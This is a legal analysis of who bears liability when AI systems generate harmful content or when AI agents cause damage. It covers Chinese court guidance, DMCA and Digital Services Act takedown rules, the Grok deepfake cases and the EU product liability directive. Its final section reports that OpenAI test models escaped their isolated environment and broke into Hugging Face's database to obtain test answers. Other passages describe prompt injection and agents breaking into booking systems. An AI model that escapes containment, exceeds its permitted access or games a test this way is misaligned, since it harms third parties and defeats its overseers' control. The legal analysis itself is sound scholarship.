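For generated content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights, the guidance adopts the Civil Code's notice rule for internet platforms. A provider that receives a notice is liable for the damage if it does not promptly stop generating the content. It must also take measures such as blocking the prompts that produced the content, according to 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, a China Youth Daily report. If a user deliberately provoked the content, the user is liable. In urgent cases, such as a sexual deepfake, the victim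 can ask for an injunction requiring the provider to act before the harm spreads.

In copyright cases, a company cannot escape liability just because an AI system made the work. Courts must match the company's responsibility to its control, considering its business model, its part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions it took and how much it earned. These are largely the factors from the Hangzhou Ultraman case. The right holder must first show that the system produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. This helps claimants considerably by shifting some of the burden to the party that has the evidence. Companies that give away open-source code and disclose its functions and security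 risks can escape liability.

In March 2026, the president of China's top court told the national legislature that courts had respected a "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*). But when the court's judicial committee discussed the guidance, it wanted judges to restrain AI companies' urge for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety (人民法院报, 2026, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*). The same article mentions a second case about a false AI answer, in which a provider was liable after its system invented criminal charges.

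An AI agent developer's liability will depend largely on whether a court regards the agent as a service or a product. 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) notes that the guidance also defines AI products and their defects. A robot or a car fits that category more easily than software that runs on a developer's servers and books travel. If courts treat such an agent as a service, its developer will face the duty of care from the chatbot case, which should become more demanding the more the agent can do. "Stop generating" is a poor remedy for a victim whose files are already gone, so a court that follows the Hangzhou reasoning would have to look for precautions the developer could have taken before the agent acted.

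## Notice-and-action rules for platforms and their fit with AI agents

The notice rule in the Chinese guidance comes from internet platform law, and American and European platform law sets out the procedure in much more detail. Somebody reports illegal material to a service, which then has to assess the report and act on it. The main American example is section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers illegal content of every kind.

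Neither law makes a service liable for what its users store. Section 512 is a safe harbour, so a host that meets its conditions owes no damages for its users' infringements. The Supreme Court held in *Cox* that a host that ignores the procedure loses this protection but is not liable for that reason alone. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act similarly protects a host that does not know about illegal content, provided it removes the content promptly after finding out. Both laws still allow some injunctions against a protected host.

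Articles 16, 17 and 23 of the Digital Services Act impose procedural duties. A regulator can fine a host for having no complaint form even if nothing on its servers is illegal. Users can also claim compensation for losses that such a breach causes, but the wrong is the host's faulty procedure, not any illegal content.

### From notice to appeal

Suppose a publisher finds a scan of its textbook on a file-hosting site. Section 512, reproduced in govinfo's *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, requires a signed notice to the contact the site has registered with the Copyright Office. The publisher must identify the book and the file, give enough information to find the file, and say it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. It must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that it has authority to act for the copyright owner.

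Under Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a notice should include a reasoned explanation of why the reported content is illegal, the content's exact electronic location (normally a web address), the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their names.

To keep its protection, an American host checks that the notice is complete and removes the file "expeditiously", for which the statute sets no deadline in days. It does not have to decide whether the publisher is right. A European host must decide, diligently and objectively, then tell the publisher the outcome and disclose any use of automated tools. As in the German copyright cases, a notice counts only if the host can recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, so the host can leave arguably illegal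 material up without losing its immunity. Neither system requires hosts to search for illegal material in general, and Article 8 forbids EU countries to impose such a duty.

In Europe, Article 17 entitles the person who uploaded the file to a statement of reasons covering the facts, the law or contract term he allegedly broke, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision. An American host only has to tell him promptly that it has removed the file.

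He can then object. In the United States he sends a counter-notice, which according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* must include his name, address and telephone number and his consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must restore the file after ten to fourteen business days unless the publisher sues him first. This form is frightening for someone who merely thinks a company has made a mistake. In Europe he can appeal to the host for free, and so can the publisher if the host rejected its notice. Either can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding. The European appeal rights apply to online platforms, meaning hosts that make users' content available to the public. Small platforms are exempt.

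Both laws also deal with repeat offenders. Section 512 requires the policy against repeat infringers that the music companies cited in *Cox* to provide for termination only "in appropriate circumstances", and does not define how many infringements that takes. Article 23 requires a platform to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time, and to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. Under American law, an uploader can sue over a false notice but has to show that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts.

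### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 is stricter and narrower. It covers intimate pictures and videos, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the material and any known identical copies, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) by the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC has enforced this rule since 19 May 2026 and runs a website where victims can complain about platforms that have no request process.

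Unlike section 512, this is an enforceable duty. A platform that breaches it faces civil fines of up to $53,088, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The FTC's chairman also wants platforms to give each request an identifying number so that the victim, the platform and the agency can all follow it, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

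An experiment from the year before the Act suggests why a legal duty matters. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. The sample was small and covered one platform, but the images were alike, so the type of complaint is the obvious explanation for the difference.

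The Act has its own weaknesses. It has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, so a cautious platform will remove nearly everything that people report. Its rule on "known identical copies" is also much narrower than German hosts' duty to prevent similar infringements, because it doesn't cover a slightly altered picture. And the Act applies mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for users' content. An AI system that digitally undresses someone in a private chat is hard to fit into that definition, although the social network where the picture ends up does fit.

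### How accurate notices are

The classic study of the DMCA procedure is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016). They drew a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests from a set of 108 million in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Almost all of the requests had gone to Google's web search, mostly from companies that send them automatically. In about 4 percent, which would be some 4.5 million requests in the whole set, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Counting other defects, such as missing information or a plausible case of fair use, about 28 percent were questionable.

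A questionable notice may still concern a real infringement, and the researchers could not have a court check each one. The data are also more than ten years old. But the accompanying interviews explain why errors persist. Some hosts said they removed material despite doubts because they feared losing the safe harbour, and very few users sent counter-notices.

The Digital Services Act has produced far more data, though less about notices than one might hope. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, comparing them with one another and with the platforms' separate transparency reports. A considerable share was inconsistent, and X's were the most inconsistent. The entries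 are the platforms' own descriptions of their decisions, so even a consistent entry does not show whether the removal was right.

Appeals give a better idea of how often platforms make mistakes. According to figures the European Commission released in early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal appeals over two years, and the platforms reversed about 30 percent, or roughly 50 million. Independent dispute bodies handled over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate among all decisions is presumably much lower. Most of these decisions also enforced the platforms' own rules, and many began with the platform's software rather than a notice. Still, the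 number of reversals is large, and far more people used the internal appeals than ever seem to have risked an American counter-notice.

### Checks before publication

A takedown procedure can work as intended without protecting the victim. In 2018, somebody placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number, all without her consent. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

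On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a marketplace operator is responsible under data protection law for personal data in the advertisements it publishes. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before they appear, and then to verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If the operator can establish neither, it must refuse the advertisement. It must also take security measures against copying.

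Russmedia could not rely on the safe harbour for hosts, because that protection does not cover a company's own breaches of data protection law. The court also did not regard the required checks as general monitoring. This second conclusion is a little hard to accept, since an operator can find the sensitive advertisements only by looking at all of them.

The facts in Russmedia predate the Digital Services Act, but the law firm August Debouzy, in *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms*, thinks the reasoning would very likely apply under the Act. Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, notes that commentators disagree about how far the judgment extends beyond its facts. Russmedia's terms let it reuse advertisements for its own purposes, which made it more than a passive host. A court could treat a service that claims no such rights differently.

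If the judgment extends further, it could matter more to agent developers than the notice rules do. An agent can stop and ask for proof of consent before publishing a stranger's photograph and telephone number. Removing them after publication may be too late, even within an hour, as in Russmedia's case.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the network with Grok, and many used it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. That is about 270,000 a day, far too many for victims to find and report one by one. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing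 clothing.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could investigate the spread of the images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, along with pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, by 14 October, X had closed a gap that let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom then set aside the child protection part of the case without making findings and concentrated on illegal content. It could still fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters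 had found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case concerns whether X, before adding Grok, assessed and reduced the risks that its services create for society, as the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. The Commission did not accuse X of ignoring notices. A fine could reach 6 percent of turnover, according to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*. By early December the Commission had not reached a decision.

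In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X may have regarded it as a separate service. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week her article appeared. She asks whether another ban is much use if the authorities do not enforce existing rules.

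A civil court acted much faster. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February and sued later that month. The companies' lawyers replied in March that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still permitted such images. On 9 March, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and had Grok make a video of him undressing. In its *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), the Amsterdam District Court treated this as good reason to doubt the safeguards. The companies had also weakened their case by arguing that perfect compliance was technically impossible.

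The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images of people living in the Netherlands who had not expressly consented to being undressed, and from producing child sexual abuse material in the country. X may not offer Grok on its network while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people. xAI and the two X companies each face a penalty of 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million euros. The penalties are payable to Offlimits, whereas in Germany they go to the state. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so it is not a final decision (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

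xAI had argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is liable for them. This is close to German disturber liability. Offlimits did not have to give the address of a single stored image either, because it was asking the court to restrict a function.

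In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November 2026. They allege that executives removed standard safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). They also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the companies of misleading the public about safety. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

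### Whether an agent service is a host

Parts of an agent service easily fit the Digital Services Act's definition of hosting, since the developer stores users' uploaded files, instructions and saved conversations. If the developer also runs a public store where users share ready-made skills for their agents, it probably counts as an online platform for that store, with the Act's duties on appeals and suspensions. But as Feng noted, the definition of hosting covers only information that users provide, not text that a model generates. When an agent cancels a booking on someone else's website, the cancellation also falls outside the definition because it is not stored information.

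According to a recital of the Act, when a company offers several services, each rule applies only to the services within that rule's scope. The developer is therefore a host for only part of what happens during a task. In the American example, a student's agent downloads a pirated textbook, saves it in her online workspace and emails it to the thirty people in her class. Storing the file in the workspace looks like hosting, although the publisher could object that the agent, not the student, provided it. Section 512 may suit the developer slightly better here, because it covers storage "at the direction of a user" and does not require the user to have supplied the material. Under either law, the immunity covers storing the book but does not obviously extend to downloading or emailing it.

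A takedown notice would do the publisher little good. The publisher cannot see into the student's workspace, so it cannot identify the file. Even if the file were deleted, thirty copies would remain in other people's mailboxes.

A developer that falls outside these rules loses an immunity, but whether it is liable still depends on the ordinary law of copyright, negligence or injunctions. It also avoids the duty to provide a complaint form, give reasons and hear appeals. Victims are worse off. If an agent breaks into a gym's booking system, for example, the gym's owner may find that the developer has a form for reporting a stolen photograph but none for reporting the break-in.

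### A notice about an action

The gym owner has no web address to report. He has only a time, an account name, some server log entries and a customer's complaint that she lost her place. He may not know whose agent it was, since an agent that works through its user's browser can look much like the user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving AI systems identifiers that the people dealing with them could check. Without something like this, a victim may not know where to send a notice.

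If the notice reaches the right developer, the nearest equivalent of a takedown is to suspend the user's account. The developer can do this within minutes, and Article 23 already contains a model, with a prior warning and a limited period. Suspension makes sense for a user who keeps telling agents to break into systems. But when a user asked for a place in a fitness class and had no idea what the agent would do, suspending her account punishes the wrong person and leaves the same agent running for everyone else.

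Blocking agents from the gym's site protects the gym from all of the developer's users at once. The owner can easily prove that the site is his, and the developer can apply the block without understanding what went wrong. But a complete block also stops members who use agents to book classes honestly, so it would often be better to let agents read the timetable and make bookings but not change other people's. Website owners could also abuse the procedure. An online shop might report agents as a security risk when its real objection is that they compare its prices. The case for a block is weaker still when the person asking for it does not own the site. A publisher who wants agents kept away from an alleged pirate library is making a claim about somebody else's business, so the developer should want a court decision or very clear evidence.

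Neither measure changes the agent's tendency to go around obstacles. A notice meant to change that has to describe the behaviour, and the best precedents come from security research, where people have long reported software flaws to the companies that can repair them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI. Reporters would use a standard form covering the system and its version, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and who it could harm. Companies would run disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company whose system might have the same flaw. Takedown law has no equivalent to this sharing of reports, which would be useful because developers train their models in similar ways and a trick that works on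 one often works on others.

A similar, unplanned exchange took place in Amsterdam. When Offlimits said that Grok could still undress people in images, the companies' lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, all of which an engineer could reasonably want. The companies then repeated the prompts, reported that Grok on X refused them, and treated this as an answer, but the judge did not. A model can refuse a request today that it accepted yesterday, so a fair test would run many versions of the prompt and count how often the safeguards fail.

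The gym owner could not have supplied the prompts, because only the user and the developer have them. A takedown notice puts the burden of locating the material on the sender, who can usually see it. For an agent's actions, the victim would instead have to describe what happened and when, and the developer would have to find the task in its own records. The developer would therefore need to keep logs for long enough and preserve the relevant ones once a notice arrives.

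The gym's customer wants her place back. An agent that still has access could sometimes reverse its own action, for instance by restoring a deleted booking or recalling a payment. But an agent that has broken into a system should not enter it again without the owner's permission, even to repair the damage.

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline would suit only some of these measures. A developer can suspend an account, block a site or preserve its logs within two days, but finding out why a model misbehaves, retraining it and testing the result may take weeks. A workable rule might therefore require the developer to impose a temporary restriction quickly, make a lasting correction within a reasonable time, and report to the person who complained. The developer would have to show that the behaviour had become much rarer, since developers can seldom show that a behaviour will never recur.

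Wrong decisions would also affect more people. When a host wrongly removes a file, one uploader loses it, receives reasons and can appeal. A developer that wrongly trains its agents to refuse a kind of task takes that use away from millions of people, and most of them will never know that a complaint was the cause. Individual statements of reasons would be little help to them, but the developer could publish each restriction with the reason for it and let users and website owners challenge it. Many copyright notices turned out to be questionable, and acting on a mistaken report would do more harm here than removing one search result, so a developer should check a report carefully before changing a model in response.

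A developer outside the safe harbour may also have little reason to open such a channel voluntarily. It gets nothing comparable to the immunity a host receives for accepting notices, and each report may later help a claimant prove that it knew about the danger. A lawyer could sensibly advise it to make reporting difficult. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by making the channel compulsory, as the Digital Services Act does for hosts, or by giving some legal protection to developers that investigate reports and act on them promptly.

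## The European Union's product liability without fault for software

A European consumer whose AI agent deletes her family photographs will soon be able to claim damages without first sending anyone a notice. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate anyone the product harms, however carefully the manufacturer worked, and software counts as a product. The new directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that this is a day earlier than the date in the original text. Member states must write the directive into national law, so the consumer would sue under her own country's version.

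Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now makes clear in its recitals, which guide courts in reading its articles, that software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. The Hangzhou court's first reason for rejecting strict liability, that a chatbot is a service, would therefore fail in the EU.

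Mere information is still not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian newspaper's health column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice hurt her foot, but her claim failed because the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. A developer could compare a chatbot's false medical answer to that column. The patient would reply that the newspaper only carried somebody's advice, while the chatbot produced the answer by malfunctioning. The directive does not settle this. A developer will find the argument harder to make about an agent that deletes a folder, because deleting a folder is an action, not advice.

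### Whose losses count

The claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. She does not have to prove fault.

The directive recognises only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data. Suppose an agent tidying a freelance translator's laptop deletes her holiday photographs and a client's manuscript. She can claim the cost of recovering the photographs, though if she has a backup there may be no loss to claim. She cannot claim for the manuscript, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if she also used the file privately. If the agent had ruined the laptop, she could have claimed for it despite using it for work, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. The European Union made the rule on data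 stricter to avoid too many lawsuits.

The directive compensates only natural persons, although an insurer that has compensated one can take over the claim. A company therefore cannot sue under the directive if an agent breaks into its computers. If the gym with the hacked booking system belonged to a sole trader, he would qualify as a natural person, but the directive would not cover damage to his booking records because they are professional data.

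The directive also does not cover pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. The customer who lost her place in the fitness class therefore has no claim under it, and neither does the user whose agent committed him to a five-figure sponsorship. Harm to reputation and privacy is not covered either, so the directive would not have helped the publishers who sued Google in Munich. All of these victims keep whatever claims they have under contract law, ordinary negligence law or data protection law.

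In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have left national fault rules in place but made claims against AI companies under those rules easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. A hacked company could have relied on these provisions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A hacked company still has to prove negligence under national law, without special EU rules to help it.

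Claims for the losses that do count can be very small or very large. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a 500-euro threshold for property damage disappears, and the directive also forbids states to cap a manufacturer's liability. The translator might not go to court over 200 euros, but a consumer association could bring many such claims together. In its comments on the German bill, the business chambers' association DIHK objected that collective claims with outside funding would put Germany at a disadvantage as a business location.

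### When an agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes poor reports.

Warnings protect a manufacturer less under EU law than they protected the chatbot company in Hangzhou. A European court will take a warning into account, but according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice under the chat window that the agent makes mistakes will therefore not excuse the deletion of someone's photographs.

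Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. One example in the recitals is a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who has approved forty harmless steps and approves the forty-first without reading it is similar, so a developer cannot assume that a confirmation button always makes the agent safe.

Deliberate crime is harder to bring under the directive. If a man tells an agent to break into his former partner's email, and she becomes ill as a result, she has suffered a recognised kind of damage. But the recitals extend foreseeable use only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and a break-in would be hard to describe that way. She could argue that Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and that the public may expect an agent to refuse such a plainly criminal request. That argument seems reasonable,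 but no court has ruled on it yet.

An agent's unpredictability does not excuse its developer. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated unpredictability as a reason against strict liability.

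Poor cybersecurity can also be a defect, which matters for prompt injection. Nobody can yet prevent prompt injection completely, so a developer can fairly argue that the public is not entitled to expect complete protection. But the public might still be entitled to expect that an agent reading strangers' web pages cannot delete a whole photo library without asking the user. The claimant's case is strongest where a simple limit on the agent's powers would have prevented the loss.

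### Control after the sale

The maker of a kettle can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the kettle left the factory. Under Article 11, software companies largely lose this defence. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and during that time the manufacturer is liable for defects in its software, including those introduced by an update. This rule always applies to a hosted agent, because the agent never leaves its developer's control.

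The company is also liable if the product lacked an update it needed to stay safe, although under the recitals the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. A company may therefore stop supporting an old agent, but it risks paying for the harm if it could still have repaired the agent. If the company offers the repair and the user does not install it, the missing update is no longer within the company's control.

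Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so what the company's own engineers knew does not matter. Knowledge that emerges after release also counts while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Once a researcher publishes a way of hijacking agents, the developer of a hosted agent can therefore hardly keep arguing that the weakness was undiscoverable. Member states may restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

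Updates can also bring agents now in use under the new directive. The old directive still governs products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, but a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software upgrade or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. A minor repair would not qualify, but replacing an agent's model with a much more capable one could if it creates new risks that the original risk assessment did not foresee.

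### Getting at the evidence

The translator cannot know why the agent deleted her photographs, since the records are on the developer's servers. Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She might ask for the task log, the system prompt and the safety test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. The developer can also ask for evidence she holds, such as her instructions to the agent.

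Article 10 then eases her burden of proof. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

1. The developer fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing log counts if the law required one.
3. The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals mention a glass bottle that explodes, and an agent that empties a photo library when asked to sort it seems comparable.

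If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works inside. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by using its logs to show that she had told the agent to delete the folder.

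The directive's disclosure rule applies to the defendant in a lawsuit and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This gap could matter for agents. If an injured person sues the business that deployed the agent, and only the model's developer has the logs, the directive does not help her obtain them. It also does not help someone who does not yet know whose agent caused the harm.

### When someone else caused the harm too

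Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a recipe website, and a user's agent reads them and wipes the user's private files, which cost 3,000 euros to restore. The outsider is the primary wrongdoer, but nobody can find him. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability. If the agent was defective, its developer owes the full 3,000 euros and can try to recover the money from the outsider under national law. The recitals give a very similar example, in which a third party exploits a security vulnerability.

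The developer, though not at fault, then pays for contributing to another person's wrong. The victim gets compensation but no order to change the product, which is the reverse of German disturber liability. The directive avoids the difficulty with innocent requests because the claim rests on a defect in the product.

But a developer is liable under Article 13 for what criminals do with its agents only if the claimant establishes a defect. If the agent was as safe as the public could expect and a very skilled attacker still got past its defences, the developer owes nothing, even though its agent did the damage.

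A victim's own negligence can reduce his claim. If the victim is the user, the developer might argue that he ignored a security update or gave the agent far more access than the task needed. The same argument does not work against a bystander's claim, because the user is then a third party, and a third party's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability.

### Models, skills and open-source software

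Many agents combine one company's model with another company's software. The company that sells the finished agent under its own name is a manufacturer and is liable for defective components that it built in. If the model was defective and made the agent defective, the model's developer is also liable, and the victim can demand full compensation from either company. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent maker's instructions. A company that substantially modifies another developer's model outside that developer's control, and then puts the result on the market, also becomes a manufacturer.

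An agent's developer is responsible for another firm's add-on skill if the developer consents to its integration, either by authorising it or by presenting the skill as part of the agent. Making the connection technically possible does not count as consent. A developer that promotes selected skills inside its product therefore takes on more risk than one that only publishes an open interface.

The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that develops a product for its own use. An AI company that first puts an internal research agent into use in the Union could therefore be liable if the agent destroys a private person's files. If the agent breaks into another company, as in the Hugging Face case, that company again cannot claim because it is not a natural person.

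Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds a volunteer's open-source agent code into a paid product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteer is not. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or asks for personal data for purposes other than improving the software. It is less clear whether the exemption covers companies that give away model weights to attract customers to their paid services. Januschewsky, who builds his own software, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably would not qualify. Models whose licences restrict use or redistribution may not qualify either, because the recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, change and share.

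### National laws in December 2026

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt their laws, and many were late. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), to parliament in February. It is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. According to Januschewsky, parliament passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

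If a country is late in implementing the directive, a victim there cannot rely on it directly against a private company, because a directive does not bind private parties until it is implemented. She has to use the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The national laws that implement the directive may also differ, although it forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except where it allows them to. Finland and Sweden, for example, have proposed softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" that a claimant must face before the court eases her burden of proof. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether that is permissible.

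### Whether defect is negligence under another name

If a product is defective only when it is less safe than people may expect, a court has to decide how safe it should have been, which looks a lot like asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Lawyers have argued about this since the 1985 directive, which used much the same test.

German case law supports both sides. In 1995 the BGH held a drinks company strictly liable for a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a fine crack, even if no reasonable inspection would have found it. But in 2009, in a case about side airbags that had inflated without a collision, the BGH asked which safety measures had been technically possible and reasonable when the car went on sale. It judged design defects by the same objective standard as a manufacturer's duty of care in negligence.

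English judges applying the 1985 directive have disagreed as well. In 2001 the High Court held the blood authorities liable for blood infected with hepatitis C and considered it irrelevant that they could not have avoided the infection. In 2016, in a case about a broken artificial hip, another High Court judge thought a court could consider whether the risk was avoidable and what a safer design would have cost.

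Some differences from negligence remain even if courts follow the airbag judgment. A manufacturer is liable for a supplier's defective component even if it chose and checked the supplier carefully. It cannot defend itself by arguing that its engineers knew less than the best in the field. Claimants can also use disclosure and the presumptions, which may matter more in practice than the wording of the standard.

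Software ought to be treated like the airbag, since every copy is the same and a flaw in one is a flaw in the design of all. AI agents complicate this because the same agent can do a task correctly many times and then fail. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once in a million tasks. If 35 million people each give it one task a week, it will delete about 35 wrong folders a week. A court that compares each deletion to the exploding bottle will make the developer pay for all the private data in those folders. If the court follows the airbag judgment instead, it will first ask whether a reasonable design would have failed less often, and may find that an agent with one failure in a million tasks is as safe as anyone can expect. The recital on unexpected behaviour favours the victims, but it concerns products that keep learning after release, and many agents make such mistakes without having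 learned anything new.

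## American proposals to make developers liable for what their agents do

The European directive gives no compensation to a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California and several campaign groups have since sued OpenAI under existing law, and some members of Congress want to change the law.

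### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its models had caused the intrusion while it was testing how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI had deliberately made the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, less likely than usual to refuse such work. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its database to get them.

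The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. In its July statement, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, but according to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

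Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test could continue.

Both companies describe the agents as single-minded, not malicious. OpenAI thinks they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

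### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware did the same a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

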